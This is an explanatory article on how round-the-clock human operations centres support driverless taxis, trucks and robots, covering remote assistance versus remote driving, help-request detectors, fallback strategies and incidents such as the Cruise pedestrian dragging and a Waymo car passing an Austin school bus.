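# Round-the-clock human operations centres for robots and driverless vehicles

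## What is an operations centre for robots and driverless vehicles?

An operations centre for robots and driverless vehicles is a place, or a linked set of places, where staff support a fleet of machines remotely. The machines' own software normally controls their movement. When the software cannot handle a situation, or something goes wrong in or around a machine, a person in the centre can give the machine information, stop it, send a colleague to it or, in some systems, steer it. Anyone in the centre who can influence what a machine does is a remote operator, whatever the company calls the job. Fleets that run at all hours need a centre that is staffed at all hours. Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, runs day and night shifts so that its trucks can drive around the clock (Aurora, 2026).

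*Fleet response*, published in 2024 by the American driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes an ordinary request for help. A driverless taxi reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The sensors detect the cones, but the software cannot determine which lane they close, so it sends that question to the centre. An employee there views live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional reconstruction of what the software has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. The software weighs the answer against current sensor data, chooses a path and drives on. The employee returns to a common pool and may get the next request from a different car, as Waymo explained in a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey.

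The car stays in control while it waits for an answer. Its software keeps steering, braking and reassessing the scene, and often the scene changes so that the question no longer needs an answer. In the letter, Waymo said its cars settle the "vast majority" of requests before an agent responds. If a car stops and cannot start again, the company sends a roadside crew to retrieve it (on-site recovery). The 2024 account describes a service in four cities that covered tens of thousands of miles a day. By February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, but the company still described the exchange between car and agent in much the same way.

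### The machine and its limits

Driverless taxis, drones and humanoid robots are embodied AI systems, which are AI-controlled machines that sense and act in the physical world. Some authors prefer the term physical AI. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. If the robot fumbles the cup, it may break it or end up in a position from which it can't continue the original plan. A person may then have to fix the problem before the robot can try again, whereas software that only produces text can retry immediately.

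Designers limit such trouble by deciding in advance where and when a system may work. These conditions, such as place, speed, weather and light, make up its operational design domain. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which the carmaker dropped from its latest model update in early 2026, had an unusually clear one. According to IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), the system worked only on certain German and American motorways, in heavy traffic and fine weather, at up to 95 km/h. When it reached the limits of its domain, the person in the driver's seat had ten seconds to take back the wheel. A driverless taxi has no such person, which is the main reason for having an operations centre.

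An out-of-distribution situation is one that differs enough from the system's training data to make its outputs unreliable. For example, Gao and colleagues' robot may correctly recognise a cup of a new shape but have no reliable way to grip it. People often confuse being out of distribution with being outside the operational design domain. Engineers can write down the domain as a set of streets, speeds and kinds of weather, but nobody can list everything that the training data failed to cover. If a lorry spills a load of shop mannequins on a mapped street on a dry afternoon, the scene is well inside a city taxi's domain but probably far outside its training. Conversely, a company may keep its cars off the road in snow even though the software has trained on plenty of it. Leaving the domain is therefore fairly easy to detect with a map and a weather report, but detecting an unfamiliar situation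 is a research problem in its own right.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, distinguish it from the minimum risk manoeuvre, the movement that gets the vehicle there. For example, an Aurora truck that receives no answer from the centre may pull off the freeway, and once stopped there it is in a minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, since a stopped vehicle can still block an ambulance or sit in the path of fast traffic. Waymo has built a tool for nudging a stopped car out of a fast lane and fully onto the shoulder, which suggests that the company does not expect every stop to happen in a good place. By February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

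### Who controls the movement

The work in a centre can usefully be divided by who controls the machine's movement, though people loosely call all of it "remote control". In remote monitoring, a person watches while the machine controls itself. In remote assistance, the person sends information or advice, but the machine still controls itself. In remote driving, the person controls the movement in real time from a distance. Engineers who work on robots other than vehicles usually call remote driving "teleoperation", though some authors use the word for all remote work.

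The usual reference for these terms is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) quote the definitions from its 2021 edition in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. Remote assistance means that a distant person responds to an event by giving a driverless vehicle information or advice, so that the trip can continue "when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS, or automated driving system, is the hardware and software that do the driving. Remote driving means "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT", the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. The standard allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, provided that the person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls, but other bodies require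 the remote driver to be outside it. SAE International (2026) issued a new edition of J3016 on 20 September 2026, so the 2021 wording is no longer current, but Shi and colleagues rely on it, as do the companies in their letters to Markey.

Shi and colleagues, mostly at German research institutes and universities, think the 2021 definitions leave too much open. They divide the vehicle's software into three stages: sensing what is around the vehicle, planning where it should go, and acting by turning the wheel or pressing the brake. They count the operator as assisting if the software uses the operator's input only for sensing or planning, and as driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators at the acting stage.

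An operator can use a steering wheel and pedals and still be providing only remote assistance. Suppose that a car stops for a dark patch on the road, which may be a shadow or an obstacle, and the operator "drives" straight over it on the screen. Shi and colleagues count this as remote assistance if the car's software treats the operator's input only as confirmation that the patch is harmless, and then plans and drives its own path. An inspector who wants to know which kind of work a company does therefore has to look at the software in the vehicle, because the equipment on the desk doesn't settle the question.

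They refine J3016 in two further ways. First, a person as well as the machine may initiate assistance, for instance when an operator notices a defect and takes the vehicle out of service. Second, they do not treat monitoring as a separate kind of work, arguing that nobody can watch effectively without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. Hans and Walter, however, list it separately. The distinction is useful for an operations centre because watching takes staff time whether or not anything happens, and companies differ on how much of it they do. Waymo says that its agents do not continuously watch any car or group of cars. Zoox, an American robotaxi company, told Markey that its staff monitor the fleet but do not get involved until a vehicle sends a request.

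Some actions fit neither assistance nor driving very well, such as ordering a safe stop, releasing a waiting vehicle, switching off the driving system or sounding the horn. Wolf and others, cited by Shi and colleagues, call this "remote intervention". The operator briefly overrides the machine without taking over the continuous task of driving.

Advice can also strongly affect what a vehicle does. Waymo's agents can say which lane is closed, ask a car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. In one of the company's examples, an agent guides a car on a narrow, blocked street to use a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to make room for a truck. The software can reject advice or wait before following it. In another example, it delays following a proposed path because a cyclist is about to enter it. But Shi and colleagues point out that when an assistant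 marks an area as drivable although the software has detected an object there, the software may then ignore that object, which may weaken its collision avoidance. They therefore require the assistant to keep watching whenever the advice takes a vehicle outside its operational design domain. The vehicle still controls its movement in that situation, but its safety depends partly on the assistant.

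The choice between remote assistance and remote driving matters most when the software cannot handle the road ahead. Hans and Walter consider a driverless truck on a surface street with several miles of missing lane markings. A remote driver could take it through. A remote assistant can resolve only one local problem at a time, usually after the truck has stopped, and cannot supply a driving ability that the software lacks. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving and so has an interest in the comparison, but the logic holds. Hans and Walter also plausibly explain why companies such as Waymo and Zoox chose assistance anyway. The operator's answer replaces only one input to the existing software, which makes assistance simpler to build and less demanding on the connection. Tesla keeps slow, direct remote control as a last resort. Aurora and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles,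 say that their staff cannot drive a vehicle remotely at all.

### Why a person gets the call

The taxi at the cones was stuck, or about to be, because its software could not work out how to proceed. Nothing had gone wrong and nobody was hurt. The situations in which vehicles get stuck change as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, after it had improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share was about 6%. Motional gave no totals, so the figures show that the mix of interactions changed, but not how much their number fell.

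A machine may also have been in a collision or stopped where other traffic could hit it. Staff then have to do more than explain the scene to the software. At Waymo, a separate group called the Event Response Team handles collisions, deals with the police and the rider, gathers data for regulators and arranges towing.

Operators also take calls when a person near the machine needs help, even if the machine is working perfectly. For example, a passenger may feel ill, or a police officer may want the car moved. Tesla's riders can ask for help and speak to an operator over a two-way audio link. J3016's definition of remote assistance covers only advice to a vehicle so that a trip can continue, so a company that planned its centre from that standard alone would have nobody to help a sick passenger. Shi and colleagues also deliberately leave conversations with passengers out of their scheme.

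The categories overlap. A car stuck across a junction can quickly end up in danger, and its passenger may be frightened before the software or the operator detects a problem. The categories are still worth separating because they require different skills and allow different amounts of time to respond. Operators also do routine housekeeping, such as checking a picture of the cabin to see that it is empty and clean.

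### What has to stay on board

A centre cannot react fast enough to brake a car in an emergency. Waymo gives a median one-way delay between car and agent of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Sending the picture to the agent and the answer back therefore takes roughly 0.3 seconds for the American centres, not counting the time the agent needs to respond. A car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in that time. Waymo puts the whole exchange, including the human part, at "a matter of seconds". If it takes three seconds, the car travels more than 40 metres, and a child who steps off the kerb is usually much closer than that.

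A faster network would shorten the first part but do little for the second, and any network can fail. For these reasons, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places crash avoidance within the automated driving system whenever that system performs the complete driving task. Waymo states that it did not design its help requests for avoiding collisions. Aurora has a stricter safety requirement that a specialist's failure to respond, for whatever reason, should not affect the safety of the truck.

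That requirement covers a centre that does not respond, but not one that gives a wrong answer. Every company that replied to Markey claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that a federal crash investigation involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The weakness that Shi and colleagues describe shows how such a failure could happen even in a system that works as designed. On-board safety functions let a vehicle do without the centre for a few seconds or minutes, but they do not make bad advice harmless.

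### How many driverless vehicles there are

The International Energy Agency (IEA) counted 8,000 driverless taxis in around 20 cities in 2025, more than double the number a year before. Most commercial services were in the United States and China, with others in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (Malinga, 2026) reports a lower figure from the market researcher Berg Insight, 6,500 at the end of 2025. There is no official worldwide register of these vehicles.

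Both numbers are already out of date. Waymo alone had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and 4,000 to 4,500 by October, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. Herger also cites press reports that the company is aiming for around 20,000 by the end of 2027. For 2035, the IEA cites estimates of between 700,000 and 3 million driverless taxis worldwide, a range too wide to use for staff planning. Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage; the first began commercial work on American public roads in 2025.

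Most of the public evidence about operations centres comes from taxis, because thousands of them run on public roads, among strangers, with no employee on board. A stuck warehouse robot inconveniences its owner, but a stuck taxi holds up a street, and residents, journalists and senators then ask who was supposed to be helping it. Seven companies replied to Markey's inquiry, and their letters contain a good deal about tools, training and shifts. Anyone planning a centre would first want to know how often staff step in, but Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven disclosed this. The inquiry also did not reach Baidu, WeRide or Pony.AI, the three companies that dominate driverless taxis in China.

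## How does a machine know when to ask for help?

How often staff have to step in depends on the streets, the weather and the settings engineers choose. The software sends a help request when a measurement crosses a threshold, and engineers choose both. A low threshold produces many needless calls, but raising it means some machines will carry on when they need help.

### What sets off a request

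A car can leave its operational design domain before anything goes wrong, for example when rain sets in or a diversion leads off the map. The software detects the mismatch and requests help or ends the trip. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show what this check misses. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it. The software may still fail to read the rare sign, because only a few training images contained it or because the training settings that scored best overall left that sign unlearned.

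Component faults are easier to detect, since a dead sensor stops sending data and computers can check one another. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, ranked faults by how much driving ability remained, according to its filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. A car with a tolerable fault completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. More serious faults made the car pull over, or slow down gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If the main driving system failed completely, the car braked to a stop in its lane. A field crew had to collect the car in all three of the worst states. Remote advice cannot repair a failed computer, so the centre's job in these cases is mostly to arrange on-site recovery.

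Lack of progress is a useful trigger because the machine doesn't have to diagnose the cause. A taxi that has stood at a green light for a minute has a problem. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, define being stuck as making no progress while the software is commanding motion, and they train a model to predict, up to two seconds ahead, whether a planned action will leave the robot stuck. A plain timer is cruder but fairly reliable, though the car is already in somebody's way by the time it runs out.

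Passengers and bystanders can report things that no sensor measures. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes how emergency crews in San Francisco used a Cruise car's voice link to tell the centre not to move the car, because a woman was trapped underneath. Such calls bypass the machine's software, so they are valuable when the software is wrong.

The hardest case is when a car is inside its domain and every part works, but the software may have misread the scene. Two kinds of trigger address this. High model uncertainty means that the model's output doesn't clearly favour one interpretation, such as a plastic bag over a rock. An out-of-distribution alarm means that the input is unlike the training data. Engineers need both because a neural network can classify an image with high confidence even when it resembles nothing in the training data.

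### How a detector works

One common method uses an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same job. Engineers give each model a different random sample of the same training data and then measure how far the models disagree. In familiar situations they have all learned much the same response. In unfamiliar ones they have had to guess, and they tend to guess differently. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, apply this to robot arms. An action there is a list of *d* numbers for movement, rotation and grip, and the score for a situation *s* is the variance of each number across the models, averaged over the list:

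novelty(*s*) = (1/*d*) × [Var(number 1) + … + Var(number *d*)]

Suppose three models output steering angles of 2, 2 and 3 degrees. The variance is about 0.2. If they output −10, 2 and 14 degrees, the variance is 96, although the average of 2 degrees looks normal. The method's weakness is that all the models learned from the same data, so they can produce similar wrong answers.

Another method measures distance from the training data directly. The software converts each training example *x*ᵢ into a list of numbers, φ(*x*ᵢ), that summarises its content, does the same for the new scene *x*, and finds the nearest match:

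distance(*x*) = the smallest value of ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*ᵢ)‖ over all training examples

A large distance means that the scene is unlike anything in the training data, which doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and models trained on daytime images but used at night, any of which can make ordinary streets look unfamiliar. The right response to an alarm may therefore be to clean a camera rather than to give the machine advice.

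Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, measure the distance to danger instead. A language model lists broad hazards in advance, such as high temperature or being near a human. A text model then turns each hazard and each description of a scene into a list of numbers, *h* and *e*, and the software computes:

distance to hazard = 1 − (*e* · *h*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*h*‖)

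The result is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The software treats a scene as unsafe if it is closer to a hazard than nearly all the safe scenes on record are. In the paper's example, a ladder or a person alone is fine, but a person on a ladder is too close to "Worker Injury".

Conformal prediction is a procedure for setting a threshold that nearly all safe situations fall below. Engineers collect *n* situations that the machine handled properly, score each for strangeness, and sort the scores from least to most strange. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and use the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 situations and a rate of 1%, that is the 990th score. If a new ordinary situation comes from the same conditions as the collected ones, its score has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, however poor the underlying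 model is.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of unfamiliar scenes that will score above the threshold. Engineers cannot calibrate for that share without examples of unfamiliar scenes. Researchers can also calibrate on other quantities. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), for instance, applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions. But every version depends on how well the calibration cases represent what the machine will encounter later.

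### Calling when a state is novel or risky

A robot can also have good reason to call a person in a familiar scene. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a fork close to someone's mouth. The robot may have done this many times, but there is little room for error. Their algorithm, ThriftyDAgger, therefore adds a second score, for risk. It learns from past attempts to estimate *Q*, the chance that the robot will reach its goal from the current state if it carries on alone, with a discount for goals that take longer to reach. Risk is 1 − *Q*. The robot calls a person if novelty exceeds one threshold or risk exceeds another. In novel states the risk score makes no difference, which is sensible because the estimate of *Q* is unreliable far from the training data.

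The user sets the thresholds indirectly, by stating a budget. With a budget of 1%, the software places each threshold at the value that only 1% of past states exceeded. It hands control back only when the robot's proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the risk has fallen below the median of past states. This test is stricter than the one for calling, so control does not flip back and forth. In a simulated task in which an arm had to thread a ring over a peg, novelty triggered calls in 1.15% of steps and risk in another 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe each figure as roughly within budget, but the person helping the robot gets both kinds of call, in nearly 2% of steps.

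After training with this rule, the robot completed the task alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either score. They then asked ten people to supervise three simulated arms at once. Between calls, the participants played a card-matching game that stood in for other work. Two other algorithms, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, called a person when they predicted that the robot's action would differ from a human's. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch all three arms and decide when to step in, so they could not play the game. The table gives averages per session of 350 time steps.

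| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game | not reported |

ThriftyDAgger completed 80% more tasks than the next best method, and the participants found 58% more pairs. Perhaps more interesting for an operations centre, people who only watched the robots under HG-DAgger got no more work out of them than people who played cards until LazyDAgger alerted them. But the study was small, with short sessions and participants aged 18 to 37. They controlled the arms directly, which is closer to remote driving than to answering a query from a taxi. The arms were also simulated, so they could wait for help without blocking a street.

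Hoque and colleagues suggest that a call budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. That may suit a laboratory or a warehouse where the robots can wait until morning, but not a taxi service, because having fewer operators on shift at 3 a.m. does not reduce the number of difficult junctions the taxis meet. Gao and colleagues make the general point that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A round-the-clock centre should staff each shift for the calls that its machines need to make.

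### Rare trouble and false alarms

Even a good detector makes mostly needless calls if real trouble is rare. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 situations, 20 of which exceed the machines' ability. A detector that catches 95% of those 20 will flag 19 and miss one. If it also gives a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,980 situations, that adds about 100 calls. The centre then gets about 119 calls, roughly five in six of them needless.

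Real detectors can do worse. Ganai and colleagues tested theirs on data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, as it explored a room under construction. The best version correctly classed 82% of unsafe descriptions and 98% of safe ones. Replacing its text model with two others cut detection to 59% and 51%. When they put the question directly to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, it caught every unsafe description but rejected 30% of the safe ones. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 situations. This is only a rough guide, because the test data did not come from a taxi fleet and newer models may well do better.

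| Detector | Hard cases caught | False-alarm rate | Total calls | Needless calls | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, sensitive | 95% | 1% | 119 | 100 | 1 |
| Illustrative, strict | 80% | 0.1% | 26 | 10 | 4 |
| Ganai and colleagues, best version | 82% | 2% | 216 | 200 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 100% | 30% | 3,014 | 2,994 | 0 |

The strict detector looks much better to operators in the centre, because most of its calls are worth answering. It makes 90 fewer needless calls than the sensitive one but misses three more hard cases, so it is the better choice only if a miss does less harm than 30 needless calls. That could be true for a warehouse robot that might drop a parcel, but it is hard to believe for a taxi that might hit someone. Needless calls do harm beyond taking up time, though, since operators may start approving them by habit. The calculation also treats each situation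 as separate, whereas one storm or power cut can make hundreds of machines call at once.

If a machine fails to detect that it needs help, it sends no request, and no operator sees the scene. Extra staff and better training at the centre make no difference in these cases, and the centre's call records don't include them. The company may learn of one from a crash, a complaint or a later search of the driving logs. A fall in requests is therefore weak evidence of better driving, because engineers can produce the same fall by raising the threshold that triggers a request.

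### From slowing down to calling a person

After an alarm, a machine can try to resolve the problem itself before calling a person. The mildest response is to slow down, which gives the sensors more time and is often enough. If it isn't, the usual design is a series of fallbacks. Zhong and colleagues describe one for robots whose software has checked every candidate action it generated and found none acceptable. The robot first brakes to a safe stop. If that does not resolve the problem, it retraces its last movements to a position where it still had acceptable options. Then it plans again, with more candidate actions and a shorter look-ahead. If this also fails, it requests a human teleoperator and saves its recent observations so that engineers can study the case and use it for training.

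They also want developers to publish how often their robots reach each rung, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. Their full system ranks actions by predicted risk and removes any that break fixed safety limits. In simulation, it reduced the share of collisions that its predictions missed from 21% to 14%.

The order of the rungs depends on the machine. Stopping first causes few problems in a factory but can cause serious ones in traffic, so it helps that Waymo's cars can keep driving while they wait for an answer. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) adds intermediate rungs, such as restricting a machine to a smaller area or switching to more cautious control software. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* also argues that a robot that detects its own uncertainty or inability should choose a response that fits the problem rather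 than always stopping.

Some fallbacks need preparation. A large model may take several seconds to work out where a drone should land, and the drone cannot hover for long while it waits. Ganai and colleagues therefore have the model look for suitable landing places, such as empty flat roofs, during normal flight and store their coordinates. When an alarm goes off, a fast planner only has to find a route to one of these places, avoiding people, fires and other hazards.

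### When stopping does harm

Zhong and colleagues put the safe stop at the bottom of their ladder because it is always available under their assumptions about the robot's brakes, shape and sensors. Those assumptions do not cover how a stopped machine affects the people around it. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of a minimal risk condition presupposes surroundings that can adapt to a stopped vehicle.

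Their examples come from news reports, city agencies and public hearings. In 2023 around ten driverless taxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a driverless car stopped in the road near a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders moved it by hand. There was no collision, so a company that counted only crashes would have recorded a success. The examples don't include the total number of stops, so they cannot show how often stopping does harm or how many crashes it prevents. But they do show that the risk of stopping when unsure depends on where the car is.

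Tandon and colleagues also list the collision of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. In that case, however, the additional harm came from the taxi moving after it had stopped. The fullest accounts are two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

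At about 9.29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk and threw her into the next lane, in front of the empty taxi. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at about 30 km/h. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. The software had registered a collision but placed it on the side of the car. Just before contact, the laser sensors it used to locate the collision could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software therefore looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath.

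The car dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying or tracking them. One wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and at 5.8 seconds the software treated this as a loss of driving ability. That fault triggered a stop, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or program that could have contributed. The software had produced a definite but wrong result for where the impact was.

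The centre did get a call. Koopman combined the timelines in the two reports and found that remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood", and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". They could see the scene, but the software acted without waiting for their judgement. A bystander alerted the city's emergency dispatchers; as far as the reports show, no one at Cruise or its contractors did.

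Koopman suggests, without direct evidence, that anger about taxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the lane so quickly. If so, an attempt to keep cars from blocking traffic contributed to a much worse outcome. Koopman recommends that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and should not move until the software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be under the car. In this case the wait would have been short, because staff were watching about three seconds after the car first stopped.

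## What can a remote operator do, and how does the connection limit it?

Remote staff had a view of the Cruise taxi while it was still dragging the woman, but it stopped because of an on-board fault, not because a person intervened. An operator who sees a problem needs a suitable command, and it has to reach the machine in time. Companies give their staff quite different commands. The table lists the main ones, roughly from least to most control over the machine, with on-site recovery as the last resort.

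| Action | What the operator sees | What the operator sends | What the machine still checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Video of the object or place in doubt | "Yes", "no" or a choice from a list | Whether the way is clear |
| Approve a manoeuvre | Video and the machine's proposed plan | Approval, refusal or an alternative | Whether the plan is still safe when it starts |
| Propose a path | Video and a model of the scene | Points or a line to follow | Obstacles on the path, and usually the right speed |
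| Change the goal | Map, route and vehicle status | A new destination or waypoint | The route and all the driving |
| Order a stop | Video and vehicle status | One command | Where to stop, if the design leaves a choice |
| Drive remotely | Continuous live video and speed | Continuous steering, braking and acceleration | Speed cap, connection quality and, in some designs, obstacles |
| Send on-site recovery | Location, fault and last pictures | A job for a field crew | That it stays still while people work around it |

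The order is only rough. Setting a new destination changes the whole trip but leaves all the driving to the software, while a single "yes" from the operator may send a stopped car into a junction.

### Answers, approvals and paths

When an operator answers a question, the software uses the answer in place of something it could not work out itself. Hans and Walter call this "perception modification", the first of the four kinds of remote assistance they list.

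To give an approval, the operator judges a plan that the vehicle proposes. In an example from Motional's letter to Markey, a car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up and drop-off area. It stops and sends the centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area. Just before the car moves, the software checks the surroundings again and keeps the car stopped if it detects an object in the way. Motional's agents see only what the outside cameras and sensors pick up, and cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

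May Mobility's agents can permit driving choices that may take a vehicle outside the behaviour the company has approved in advance. The software still has to validate the choice, but a careless approval matters more than it would at Motional's pick-up area because the agent is granting an exception to the vehicle's usual rules.

Operators have even more influence when they can propose a path. In waypoint guidance, the operator marks points on the screen, and the software joins them into a path and chooses the speed. In trajectory guidance, the operator also sets the speed along the path, which leaves the software less to decide. Zoox's staff, whom the company calls tacticians, can see and hear what the car's sensors have picked up and see what the software intends to do next. They can assess the scene or suggest a path, and the software decides whether and how to follow it.

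A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how a centre can use such guidance after a crash. According to the NTSB (the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States), a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a school pupil, who had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote agent in Michigan called 911, the emergency number, and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. This sequence is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash, but it may not be a fixed rule. Waymo told Markey that its cars will pull over after detecting a collision whether or not an operator has confirmed it.

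Tesla's operators can change a car's destination or waypoints, lock and unlock its doors, and restart its systems. A new route helps when a car is working properly but heading for a closed street. Motional's agents can also tell a car to stop or move elsewhere while they assess an emergency scene. A centre probably needs two stop commands, one to pull over and one to stop immediately. Pulling over lets the software find a good place to stop, which keeps the car out of a junction. If someone may be under the car, the operator needs it to stop where it is, because moving it could injure them.

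### Moving a car from the centre

Waymo has a deliberately crude tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane. A specially trained agent on its US-based Event Response Team can prompt the car to roll forward a short distance at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Under Shi and colleagues' test, whether this tool counts as remote driving depends on whether the agent's prompt goes straight to the steering and motor or the software plans the movement itself, which Waymo has not disclosed. Because the car moves so slowly, what happens if it stops partway matters more than whether the tool counts as remote driving.

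Tesla allows its staff to do much more. They must first exhaust the other options, which include short, slow nudges forwards or backwards. An operator may then take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph, according to one passage in Tesla's letter, or only of a stationary car, according to another. The software caps the speed at 10 mph (16 km/h). The car also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and its own systems before it accepts a command. Tesla's reason for allowing direct control is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or a first responder.

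Since Tesla wrote to Markey in March 2026, details have emerged of one such manoeuvre going wrong, in a crash that Tesla formally classed as a remote operator collision (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). According to a machine-written summary by the Chinese finance site 金融界, *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), the car had stopped in a residential dead end in Houston in May and needed help to leave. It ended up on a grassy slope, and the operator hit a tree stump at 2 mph while trying to free it. Nobody was hurt. A low speed cap limits the damage in such a crash, but it doesn't help the operator see obstacles.

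In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, Lambert (2026) reports five such crashes by October. Lambert also points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data are crash reports, so they would not include takeovers that went well. Tesla does not publish the total number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can work out how risky they are.

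Waymo's and Zoox's descriptions of their tools date from February and March 2026, and either company may have changed its practice since. According to the letters, Tesla was the only one of the seven companies that let remote staff drive a car in traffic, even at low speed. The others rely on on-site recovery when advice fails. Motional, for example, leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may dispatch nearby field staff. A crew can fix problems that no remote command can, such as a flat tyre or a dead computer, but traffic behind the car has to wait until the crew arrives.

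### The school bus in Austin

Waymo says that its cars refuse unsafe paths and that it checks this in every software release. The industry claims more broadly that the software will not act on dangerous advice. The best public test of that claim is an Austin incident described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of case HWY26FH007.

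At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, a road with two through lanes each way and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the side, were extended. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a school bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

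The Waymo car sent the centre a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

Press reports have muddled the case slightly. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, attaches the exchange to a different incident two days later. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding, since the Board's account leaves the probable cause open. In the same article, a Waymo spokesperson said the company appreciated the Board's work and would remain "a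 committed and collaborative party to the investigation". Waymo was also running tests with the school district to understand the buses' lighting patterns. Waymo did not explain in its reply the wrong answer or why the car acted on it.

This probably happened because the car had nothing to check the answer against. When Waymo's software delayed a proposed path because of a cyclist, the cyclist was evidence against the advice. In Austin the lane ahead was clear, and the only reason to wait was the meaning of the lights and signs on the bus, which the software had queried. The software's checks protect people it has detected in its way. They are much less effective against a wrong answer about a fact, including one that makes an illegal manoeuvre look legal.

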